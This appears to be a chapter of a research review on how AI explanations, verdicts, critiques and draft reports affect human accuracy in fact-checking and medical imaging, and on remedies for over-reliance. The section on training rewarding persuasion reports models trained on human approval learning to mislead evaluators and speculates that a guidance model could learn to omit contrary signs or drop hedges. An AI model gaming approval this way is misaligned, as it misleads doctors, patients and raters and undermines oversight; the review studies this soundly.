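*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment comparing the help people get from a search engine and from a chatbot. In it, 80 crowdworkers judged 20 claims each, which other crowdworkers had written from Wikipedia articles to fool people. There were five groups of 16. The first saw only the claims. The second also saw the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs, the third saw a ChatGPT explanation that included a verdict, and the fourth saw both. The fifth saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. ChatGPT worked from the same ten paragraphs, and the verdicts shown to the third and fourth groups were right for 78% of the claims.

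| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Over all the claims, people were about as accurate with the explanation as with the passages (74% and 73%, compared with 59% unaided), and they took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation's verdict was wrong, people were right less than half the time, and they spent no longer on those claims than on the others.

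Adding the passages to the explanation did not clearly solve this. People who had both took as long as people who had only the passages, but on the claims ChatGPT got wrong, they were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for those with only the passages. The groups were small, so the gap could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the explanation helped people who had the passages.

Showing people arguments for both sides removed most of the over-reliance, but it also made them less accurate when the single verdict would have been right. Some of the arguments were easy to dismiss. For example, ChatGPT's argument against the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons was that it has 14. Others were convincing but made up, such as one that supported a false claim by ranking a baseball manager third of all time instead of fifth. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time. A current model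 would make fewer mistakes like the one about Neptune, so its arguments for the wrong side might be harder to reject.

A search for passages can miss evidence. The ten paragraphs contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims, and people were much less accurate on the rest.

### Which parts of a fact-check help

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested the outputs of a fact-checking assistant separately to see which help raters and which mislead them. The raters had to decide whether single sentences written by an AI were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. For example, an answer about green lakes mentioned phosphorus and nitrogen and continued, "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence,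 and the majority label counted as correct.

The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on fact-checks written by people. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked verbatim quotes as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a judgement. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common judgement. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that judgement.

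The raters were online workers screened for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. They could do their own research on the web. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, worked with different displays or with no help. Those with help read several warnings that the help could be misleading. The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower. It was right on only 60.5% of these.

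| What raters saw | Overall accuracy | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Judgement | No clear change | Higher | No clear change |
| Judgement and confidence | No clear change | Higher | Lower |
| Evidence and reasoning | No clear change | Higher | No clear change |
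| Evidence, reasoning and judgement | 69.8% | 86% | Lower (about 45%) |
| Evidence, reasoning, judgement and confidence | No clear change | 84% | Lower |
| Debate between two fact-checks | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row and does not appear in the paper. It shows why the fuller displays achieved so little. Showing reasoning with a judgement added about 15 points when the assistant was right and removed about 16 when it was wrong. On sentences as uncertain as these, the losses cancelled most of the gains.

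Showing raters the assistant's judgement with its reasoning or a confidence score caused significant over-reliance. Raters who saw only the judgement also did worse when the assistant was wrong, but that drop could be due to chance.

Selected evidence was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. It added eight points when the assistant was right. When the assistant was wrong, raters with the evidence scored 2.5 points higher than those with no help. That difference is not significant, so the evidence did not appear to hurt raters on sentences the assistant got wrong, but it was not shown to help them either.

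Even the overall gain is uncertain. Its p-value is 0.023, which would not be significant after a standard correction for testing nine forms of help. Evidence did significantly better than debate or a judgement with a confidence score, but not significantly better than displays that added reasoning to the evidence. In a further test, the researchers offered raters an extra hour's pay for every hour in which they were at least 80% accurate. With this bonus, raters who saw the evidence were right 72.4% of the time and those without help 68.9%, again a difference that could be due to chance.

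The bonus test also suggests that laziness isn't the main cause of over-reliance. Unaided raters with a bonus got more of the harder sentences right, but those who saw the assistant's reasoning and judgement still agreed with it when it was wrong.

Another difficulty is that Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the assistant's final judgement was right. An assistant can draw the wrong conclusion from sound quotes, and raters who saw only those quotes had good information. The experiment shows that people can often do without the assistant's conclusion. It provides much less evidence about what happens when the quotes themselves are misleading or leave out the decisive fact, the errors that matter most for guidance.

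Every form of help made raters slower. They took longest with search results alone, probably because they had to read the results without knowing which mattered.

### Dividing the sentences between people and the assistant

On all 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time. Unaided people were right 75.1% of the time individually, and 80.6% when the researchers took a majority vote of several ratings. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant was unsure, the people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the assistant 60.5%. Jain and colleagues therefore used the people's votes for those sentences and the assistant's judgement for the rest. This is a form of learning to defer, and it raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. If the raters had copied the assistant, accuracy would have stayed at 87.7%.

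The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new sentences. The gain also depends on the assistant's confidence being a reliable guide to its accuracy, as it was here.

In a test of what guidance adds to this arrangement, 264 people saw the selected evidence and gave enough ratings for majority votes. Accuracy on the 280 sentences rose to 84.5%, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. The difference between 91.3% and 89.3% is statistically significant, and this is one of the few cases in which people and a machine together have outperformed a machine that was better than the people alone.

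However, the unaided ratings in this comparison came from the first round of the study, while people from earlier rounds could join the evidence test, so some of them had more practice. A later round tested unaided and assisted raters from the same, more experienced pool at the same time. Dividing the sentences then gave 90.3% without help and 90.5% with evidence. Practice may therefore explain much of the two-point gain, a possibility the researchers acknowledge.

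By that later round, unaided individuals were right on 74.1% of the uncertain sentences, up from 67.3%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference to their accuracy, and the display with reasoning, judgement and confidence reduced it to 70.0%. This suggests not showing experienced raters the assistant's verdict, and perhaps not showing them the evidence either. Dividing the work between people and the assistant helped in both rounds, so that finding is the more reliable of the two.

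The assistant and the chatbot are both old. People would outperform a better AI fact-checker on fewer sentences, so the sentences would have to be divided between people and AI again. Sampura Research, a non-profit whose founders left Google DeepMind to continue this line of work, has received an initial grant of $11 million. Its first goal is to build better judges of AI output by combining people with AI.

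### When the sources are one click away

Many chatbots now show a verdict, an explanation and their sources together. *Show me the evidence* (January 2026) examined how people use each of these. Its 208 online participants assessed eight claims from professional fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, they saw a language model's verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and could open two source documents on the same screen. The researchers had chosen the claims so that the verdict was wrong for half of them.

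One group of participants read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of what made the model more or less certain, and a third got no explanation. They had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research. In early trial sessions, the researchers had asked only whether each claim was true, but people concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers changed the question so that participants would evaluate the AI.

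| | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the prediction when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used the prediction when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the documents | 57% | 55% | 83% |

People used correct predictions about twice as often as wrong ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference to this. They said they had relied on the documents in 67.8% of their decisions, more than on anything else. Explanations did make people far less likely to open every document. They may have pointed people to the important passages, or seemed a good enough substitute for reading everything.

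Every participant had access to the sources and saw a verdict, so the experiment can't show whether access to the sources reduced over-reliance or what would happen without a verdict. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints the study, including its findings on how often people open sources, so the two are not independent evidence.

Explanations had no effect, which seems to contradict Jain and colleagues' finding that over-reliance was clearest when a judgement came with reasoning. The difference may arise because participants who doubted a verdict could ask for more research, whereas the raters at Google DeepMind were asked to commit to an answer whenever they could. Asking for more research is often the right response to weak evidence, but someone who always did so would avoid over-reliance without ever checking a claim.

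The researchers removed the names of the sources so that people's opinions of particular outlets would not affect the results. Some participants then judged reliability by other signs, especially the presence of statistics. People could therefore trust selected evidence more than they should when it includes numbers.

### Two AIs arguing

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Each system states a verdict, but together they leave the question open, much like evidence for and against each hypothesis. Debate did not help raters in the Google DeepMind study. The assistant had not been trained to argue for an assigned side, and its two fact-checks were together twice as long as the next longest display, which may have led many raters to ignore them.

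A newer experiment had a better result. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about little-known developments in science and technology. The participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants questioned a single AI that had been told which answer to defend, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

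The improvement within the debate group is statistically significant, but the two groups started at different levels of accuracy. People who are right 41% of the time do worse than chance, so choosing again at random would raise their accuracy to 50%. The percentages fit groups of about 92 and 80 people, and at that size the gap between the final scores of 57.6% and 48.8% could be due to chance. The highest accuracy, 65.3%, came from groups of people who combined their answers in a weighted vote after the debate.

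*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, people judged more accurately after a debate than after talking to a single adviser assigned to defend the wrong answer half the time. In one experiment, many of the mistakes occurred because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence, which is a useful warning about assistants that set out to persuade. But few people would use a fact-checker that was wrong half the time, so the comparison makes debate look better than it would against a normal assistant.

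### Critiques of AI answers

A written critique points out what is wrong with an answer and leaves the rating to the person. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI to criticise summaries of a passage. One summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the kingdom was in a video game.

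The researchers asked people to find as many flaws as they could in a summary, with or without eight critiques from the model. Some of the summaries contained a flaw that their writer had planted. People found these flaws 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without. The critiques didn't seem to lead people to make many more bad criticisms, since the researchers considered 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones.

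Whether a critique is guidance depends on the decision, as with the sentence about a pleural effusion. A critique that names an error gives the answer if the task is to say whether a summary contains one, but if the task is to rate the summary from 1 to 7, the reader still has to decide whether the flaw is real and how much it matters. Even then, a set of critiques is one-sided, because the model had to produce a criticism even when the summary was perfect, and the screen showed nothing in the summary's favour.

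When shown critiques, people criticised 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without them, and the summaries' average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9. The test with planted flaws shows that at least part of this change came from better detection of flaws, but some of it could also come from a greater readiness to find fault. To separate the two, the researchers would have needed to count how often people found fault with summaries known to be flawless.

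Saunders and colleagues also compared the models' critiques with their yes-or-no judgements about whether an answer was flawed. The models could often recognise a poor answer without producing a critique that explained the problem, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. A rater who sees only the critique may therefore miss a problem that the yes-or-no judgement would have flagged.

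McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to computer code with a model called CriticGPT. In one example, a program was supposed to open only files in a safe folder, so it checked how each file's address began. CriticGPT wrote that an attacker could get around the check by giving another folder a similar name. The researchers paid experienced programmers to hide bugs like this in code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT found many more of them than other programmers from the same pool, even though those programmers spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

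CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also included more false ones. When programmers edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results were more thorough than what people wrote alone. They were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own critiques but contained fewer false bugs, so the programmers contributed mainly by deleting them. This is still valuable, because a false bug can lead a rater to mark down a correct answer.

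The critiques were also useful outside code. CriticGPT reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that one rater had called flawless, and people then checked the ones in which it reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second rater checked "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% got a similarly low rating. The two figures aren't fully comparable because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, though flagging them is useful in itself.

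Scientific reviewing raises the same questions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at a large AI conference, where some respondents praised AI reviews for catching technical mistakes that human reviewers had missed, while others complained of factual errors and misreadings. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small test in which an AI wrote a critique of a paper but gave no rating. Four people who read the critique rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The narrower range is consistent with a shared critique making people agree, though one paper is too little evidence to conclude that. Such agreement is helpful if the critique is right, but four ratings based on the same wrong critique are hardly more useful than one.

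The same would apply to Community Notes, in which volunteers write notes on misleading social media posts and others rate the notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes AI tools that would look for flaws and fabricated evidence in a note, so that raters do not approve it just because it is persuasive. Community Notes works by comparing the opinions of many different people, so giving them all the same AI critique could weaken it.

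Better-informed ratings help train AI only if they produce a better model. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether they do, because training separate models with and without critiques was too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would help, but noted that critics can also introduce new biases. When raters make different mistakes, the errors partly cancel out, but if an assistant leads them all to make the same mistake, the reward model will learn it.

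## How guidance misleads and what reduces the harm

An assistant that writes for many readers can lead them all into the same error, even if every sentence it writes is true. A text about a chest X-ray can state something false, leave out a finding, include only the true statements that favour one answer, or sound more certain than the scan justifies. Doctors would have to detect each failure differently, so a remedy for one may not work for another.

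### Four failures on one X-ray

Suppose the guidance describes fluid at the base of the right lung, but the fluid is on the left. The doctor can catch this false statement by looking at the place it names.

Suppose the guidance describes the heart and the lung bases correctly but doesn't mention a small pneumothorax, a thin rim of air at the top of the left lung. The doctor would find it only by searching the whole scan. Readers in the earlier mammography study, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), also searched less when the AI had missed a cancer. That evidence comes from few cases, since the AI missed a cancer in only 14 of the 60 mammograms.

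Guidance that selects one-sided evidence can mislead even if every sentence is true and describes something visible on the scan. In the earlier pneumonia example, an opacity raised the probability from 20% to 43%. Suppose the scan also shows lost lung volume, which points to a partial collapse, and that among patients with such an opacity, this sign is a third as common in those with pneumonia as in those without. Taking it into account would bring the probability back down to 20%. Guidance that mentions only the opacity leaves the doctor at 43%, and checking the scan confirms that the opacity is there. To notice the omission, the doctor has to think of a partial collapse.

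Confident wording can overstate how clear a finding is, even when the finding is real. For example, "There is a consolidation at the left base" might describe a faint shadow that could also come from a shallow breath. A careful radiologist would write "possible consolidation". Fluent, assured language could plausibly make people defer more to a machine, but the review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly.

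Common ways of checking generated reports cover only some of these failures. In a reader study in *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024), a radiologist kept, edited or deleted each sentence and sorted the errors into omissions, misclassifications, wrong locations, overspecific statements and others. An overspecific statement is close to an overconfident one. But a report that gives only the evidence for pneumonia could pass this check, unless the radiologist counted the missing evidence against it as an omission.

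### Good explanations of bad advice

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond when a model's advice and its explanation can both be wrong. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students, mostly from the UK and Romania, who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each read 80 scans. For each scan, the system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The advice was right 70% of the time.

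Every participant worked under four conditions, with 20 scans in each: the advice alone, the advice with a heat map of the areas that had influenced the model, the advice with a written explanation, and the advice with both. The researchers told participants that each condition used a different AI, although the same classifier produced all the advice. The model that wrote the explanations was trained on radiology-report sentences that link a finding to its evidence, so it also learned how radiologists express doubt.

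Three radiologists judged whether the advice was right and separately rated how correct each explanation was, on a scale from 1 to 7. For wrong advice, they rated how well the explanation pointed out findings that would be relevant to it. If the system wrongly suggested pneumonia, an explanation could still score well by describing a real opacity. The researchers split the ratings at the median, which gives four cases:

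| Case | Advice | Explanation | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing | Wrong | Poor | Partial lung collapse suggested, weak evidence given | The weak evidence helps people spot the error |
| Confusing | Right | Poor | Inhaled material correctly suggested, weak evidence given | People doubt good advice |
| Misleading | Wrong | Good | Bleeding in the lung suggested, sound observations given | People accept bad advice |
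| Convincing | Right | Good | Pneumonia correctly suggested, sound observations given | People accept good advice |

Guidance can mislead by presenting only the facts that favor one side, as in the example above, so more factual text isn't always safer. Participants were 10.1 percentage points more likely to agree with wrong advice when it came with a relatively good written explanation than when it came with no explanation.

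Accuracy across all the scans did not differ significantly between the conditions. But when the advice was wrong, participants who had only the written explanation were 7.3 points less accurate than those who also had a heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who had only the heat map. When the advice was right but poorly explained, participants with only the text were more accurate than those two groups, by 5.7 and 6.6 points respectively. Text seems to have made people agree more, whatever its quality. They agreed with the advice 67.3% of the time when it came with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

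Participants nevertheless ranked text as their favorite of the four conditions on average, slightly ahead of text with a heat map, and ranked the heat map alone last. They also judged the AI with heat maps to be 17% less accurate on average than the AI with text, though the two were equally accurate. A hospital that chose a display by asking its doctors would probably choose text, which did worst when the advice was wrong.

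Some effects were no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Combining text with a heat map still had a significant benefit in the revealing and convincing cases, where the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice. The uncorrected results for wrong advice (p < 0.05) warrant more caution.

The study also doesn't test guidance on its own. The model chose a label first and then wrote an explanation to support it, and participants always saw both. Without the label, over-reliance might be lower, or it might be higher, as in the exercise task of Buçinca and colleagues.

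### How expertise changes the effect

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, compared lay people with doctors in two experiments. *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026. In one experiment, 623 people without medical training each judged whether the skin marks in 12 photographs were melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or ordinary moles. They judged each photograph with and without AI. The AI was correct on ten of the 12.

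Everyone saw the model's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map, similar images with the same label, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images as input. The table shows how much each display changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
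| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations helped most when the AI was right and hurt most when it was wrong, though the extra harm compared with the bare prediction was only just significant (p = 0.035). If people always responded as they did here, explanations would keep their advantage in average accuracy over the bare prediction only while the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

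The explanations seldom invented anything, and more often applied vague criteria to features that were only partly present or hard to see. In one case the AI mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, and the explanation cited the mismatch between its two halves. Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign, but someone without training has no way of knowing how much of it a harmless mole can have. Lay people also put relatively more trust in the written explanations when dermatologists had rated them as poor. When the AI was wrong, the text made people's confidence match their accuracy less closely.

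The wording of the explanations may have contributed. Xu and colleagues note that their instructions to GPT-4V might have encouraged a confident tone. They did not compare confident explanations with cautious ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the tone from the effect of the reasons.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin images. Their first answer was right 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% with it. Wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy, and the researchers conclude that expertise protected them. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lead author Orson Xu explains that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert may form an opinion from the same explanation.

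This explanation is plausible, but the test was too hard to support it well. If physicians are right 11.5% of the time, their accuracy can fall by at most 11.5 percentage points. A doctor who replaces one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis has adopted the AI's error, but the accuracy score stays the same. For stronger evidence, the researchers gave the same task to 320 medical students and counted how many people were right only when the AI was. The share was higher among students than physicians. That measure has a similar weakness, though, because someone who knows little dermatology will fail on the cases the AI gets wrong even if they ignore it.

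Written explanations raised the physicians' accuracy by 17.7 points, and the prediction alone raised it by 25.8. Zewe reports that clinicians did best with only the prediction, but this difference was not significant. Physicians who read the explanations had a better sense of when they were likely to be right than physicians had without AI. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI.

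### Draft reports in radiology

The closest practice to guidance is the draft radiology report, which a model writes and a radiologist edits and signs. A draft may name a diagnosis, which guidance is meant to avoid, and any error the radiologist leaves in becomes part of the patient's record.

The largest test in live care took place in a system of 12 US hospitals. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported from AI drafts with the same number they had reported earlier without drafts. The average reporting time fell from 189 to 160 seconds. Radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as drafts, and found no difference in accuracy. Later corrections were about as rare with drafts (17) as without (16).

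The radiologists' edits amounted to about 31 words for every 100 in the draft for a typical chest X-ray, and about 63 for other X-rays. Some of these edits may have been stylistic. The study doesn't show how many errors in the drafts the radiologists caught or missed, and a review of 800 reports could easily miss a small rise in serious errors. Counts of later corrections include only the errors that somebody noticed.

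In a separate part of the study, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues checked whether the drafts could flag an unexpected pneumothorax that needed urgent attention. The system flagged 24 of the 33 such cases in the radiologists' final reports. For the other nine, the draft said there was no significant pneumothorax. Radiologists had described eight of those nine as small, suspected or uncertain. The count leaves out any pneumothorax that both the radiologist and the model missed, because it starts from the final reports.

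Researchers can study errors directly by planting them. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 turn the reports of 20 chest CT scans into drafts and insert one to three errors into half of the drafts. Three readers, two of them still in training, edited either a draft or a standard template for a normal scan. The median reporting time fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 seconds with a draft. The final reports contained about eight clinically significant errors in 30 draft-based reports and 11 in 29 template-based ones.

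That is encouraging, but a study with three readers could not have detected a moderate increase in errors. The drafts were based on radiologists' own reports, so apart from the planted errors they were probably better than a model's. The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, true or false. This would help a reader check false findings, but it can't highlight a finding that the draft leaves out. Four of the seven researchers worked part-time for a company that makes radiology AI.

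Drafts can also improve reports. In a study covered by the review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, radiologists given a model's preliminary reports read chest X-rays in 19.8 seconds instead of 34.2 and detected several findings more often. For example, they recognised 90.8% of cases with a widened space between the lungs, compared with 84.3% without the preliminary reports. The study's corresponding author worked for the model's developer. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists who edited AI reports received an average quality score of 4.36, compared with 4.12 for those who wrote their own.

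The time savings are largest where omissions are hardest to notice. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, the median time per chest X-ray fell from two minutes to 32 seconds, and to 12 seconds for normal X-rays. A draft that misses the only abnormality on a scan looks like a correct draft for a normal scan, so a radiologist might spend only 12 seconds on it too. AuntMinnie reports a similar pattern in mammography, where readers took 25 seconds when the AI had marked nothing and 34 seconds when it had marked four or more places.

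Radiologists may also check less as they get used to drafts. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes an experiment in which reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds, while the share of acceptable AI reports rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. The researchers observed that radiologists had become more comfortable approving reports without changes, and said this did not necessarily affect accuracy. An improving model would justify this trend, but if the model stays the same, radiologists could be learning its strengths or becoming less careful.

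People can also make a good draft worse. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), the model alone was more accurate than readers who edited reports it had filled in. The readers would have matched the model if they had changed nothing, so they must have replaced some correct entries with wrong ones.

This evidence does not provide a reliable estimate of how many errors pass from drafts into final reports. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewed 101 studies and judged none to be at low risk of bias. They found the counts of omissions and invented findings too inconsistent to combine. Time savings also varied. In one study of brain scans, AI help shortened reading from 61 to 53 seconds, but drafting the summary of the diagnosis increased editing time.

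### How training can reward persuasion

Developers could make all four failures worse without intending to, if they train a model on people's approval. Suppose 70% of a model's texts are right, and that raters approve 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones:

approval = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75

If the model becomes more accurate, so that 80% of its texts are right, approval rises to 0.80. If instead its accuracy stays the same but its writing becomes more convincing, so that raters approve 70% of the wrong texts, approval rises to 0.84. Training on approval would favour more convincing writing over greater accuracy, because raters can't identify which of their approvals were mistakes.

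*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* found that models trained on human approval got no better at their tasks, but evaluators working under time pressure accepted more of their wrong answers. The increase was 24 percentage points for questions about long passages and 18 for programming tasks. Nobody had instructed the models to deceive. A guidance model trained on doctors' ratings could similarly learn to leave out a clinical sign that is evidence against its diagnosis, or to drop the word "possible".

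SLOG's later surrogate scores correct decisions instead of approval. This removes the direct reward for persuading someone of a wrong answer, as long as the labels used to check the decisions are right. For example, the score falls if a misleading sentence about an opacity leads a doctor to wrongly diagnose pneumonia.

But a reward for good decisions can still favour persuasive text, because the score is an average over all cases. In the skin-cancer experiment, lay people were 2.9 points more accurate overall with the written explanation than with the bare prediction. Training a model to maximise their average accuracy would therefore favour the explanation, even though it lowered their accuracy by another 6.5 points on the images the AI got wrong. The bare prediction would score higher only if the developer gave errors on those images almost four times as much weight. That may be reasonable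 when a confident mistake is especially dangerous, but someone has to set the weight, and SLOG doesn't include one.

The published SLOG experiments can't show whether this happens with doctors, because a neural network made the decisions during training. There is no reason to expect assured prose to sway a network more unless the network learned that response in its own training. If doctors made the decisions instead, the surrogate would learn their habits, including any tendency to follow firm statements. More persuasive writing could explain why the pulmonologist made more false positives with SLOG's text, but so could false statements in the text.

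### Linking the text to the image

Developers can make false statements easier to catch by linking each sentence to the part of the scan it describes. If a sentence about fluid on the right came with a mark on the left, the doctor would see the contradiction.

The best evidence comes from Kayser and colleagues, but it is indirect because their heat maps marked the areas behind the model's advice, not the evidence for individual sentences. Adding a heat map to the text raised accuracy by 7.3 points when the advice was wrong. In the revealing and convincing cases together, participants with both text and a heat map were 6.3 points more accurate than those with no explanation and 7.1 points more than those with text alone. They took almost the same time per scan with both (43.1 seconds) as with text alone (42.8 seconds).

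Heat maps seem to have helped partly because people could see when they were wrong. When participants correctly rejected the advice, they rated a heat map as more useful the less correct it was. Written explanations did not show this pattern, perhaps because a poor one can still read smoothly.

Linking the text to the image helps less with the other failures. When a real opacity supports the wrong diagnosis, marking it may make that diagnosis more convincing. In the misleading and confusing cases, text with a heat map lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, though this could be due to chance. If the text omits a finding, there is no sentence to link to the image. Readers also need enough skill to judge the marked area. For the lay people in the skin-cancer experiment, a heat map did not reduce the harm from wrong predictions.

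A program can also check the text against the image before anyone reads it. *MedAutoCorrect* (2024) describes training such a program by inserting artificial errors into correct reports and having it use the scan to find and repair them. It could catch a finding that is invented or reported on the wrong side of the body. It is likely to work better on real drafts if the artificial errors closely resemble those a model makes. A checker trained on the same scans as the model that wrote the draft may fail on the same cases.

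### Leaving out uncertain statements

Another option is to remove statements when the model is unsure of them. Suppose that in the earlier effusion example, a filter removes 60 of the 80 false statements and 40 of the 180 true ones:

| | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| True statements | 180 | 140 |
| False statements | 80 | 20 |
| Share of statements that are right | 69% | 87.5% |
| Effusions not mentioned | 20 | 60 |

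The statements become more reliable, but the guidance now leaves out three times as many effusions. Whether this is an improvement depends on what doctors do when a finding is missing. The mammography results are discouraging, and so is the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, in which clinicians left more patients untreated after the system withheld its prediction. A doctor could easily take a filtered text to mean that nothing else is wrong.

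Developers can avoid this by keeping the statement and marking it as uncertain, or by listing the areas the model could not assess. A doctor who reads "Possible small effusion on the left, image unclear" knows where to look and that the finding is uncertain. But people don't always use such signals well. The lay people who saw the skin-cancer prediction also saw the model's confidence, and they still lost 14.6 points when the prediction was wrong. In the fact-checking experiments of Jain and colleagues, adding a confidence score to the assistant's judgement also did not prevent over-reliance. Neither study tested written doubts about a single finding, which a doctor might understand better than a percentage.

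### Showing the opposing case

When guidance presents only one side of the evidence, the remedy is to add the evidence it left out. In the pneumonia example, one more sentence about the loss of lung volume would correct the doctor's estimate. The experiments on legal rules and factual claims suggest that presenting arguments on both sides helps people resist a wrong answer but does some harm when the machine is right.

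This remedy depends on the quality of the counter-evidence. If the model invents a reason against a correct diagnosis, it replaces an omission with a false statement. A balanced format can also mislead, as when ConfGuide's simulated doctors wrongly ruled out collapsed lungs.

Xu and colleagues propose that the system show similar cases or conflicting features when a clinician's first diagnosis differs from the model's, and keep its explanation short in routine cases. This would limit longer reading to cases where the opposing evidence is likely to matter. It would not help when the clinician and the model make the same mistake. The clinician would also have to record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output.

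### Reading the scan first

Reading the scan before the guidance makes the doctor search the whole scan, so it is the only one of these remedies that directly addresses omissions. The doctor may still drop a correct finding if the guidance doesn't mention it.

In both of Xu and colleagues' experiments, half of the participants decided alone and then again with the AI, while the others decided with the AI and then again after its output had disappeared. The final accuracy of the two groups did not differ significantly among lay people or physicians. The researchers still call their results "clear evidence" for letting people decide first, based on how many people were right only when the AI was. Among lay people, this share was 8.4 points higher on average when the AI came first, a difference that could be due to chance. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, for those who read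 written explanations. If that result holds up, the order matters most for written explanations, the kind of text that guidance uses.

AuntMinnieEurope reports that Pesapane's team recommends that doctors first make a reading unaided and write it down, even though the team's own radiologists often abandoned correct readings after seeing the machine's error. With these records, a hospital could also count how often its doctors change a right answer to a wrong one, and use those cases in training.

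The main drawback of having radiologists commit to a full reading before seeing the draft is the added time. Drafts save time partly because radiologists don't have to write the report from scratch, and reading the scan fully first would lose some of that saving. A shorter commitment, such as marking the scan as normal or abnormal and naming the main finding, might keep most of the benefit, but none of these studies tested one.

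Guidance can also come after the doctor has finished the report. ESR's *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs* describes an AI system that compared 25,104 chest X-rays with radiologists' signed reports. It found clinically relevant omissions in 0.1% of them, or about 25 X-rays, including unreported lung nodules and pneumothoraces. The AI can't influence the first reading, and the doctor looks again only where it disagrees with the report. But the AI also can't help while the doctor is still working out what the X-ray shows.

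## Who is responsible for a guided decision

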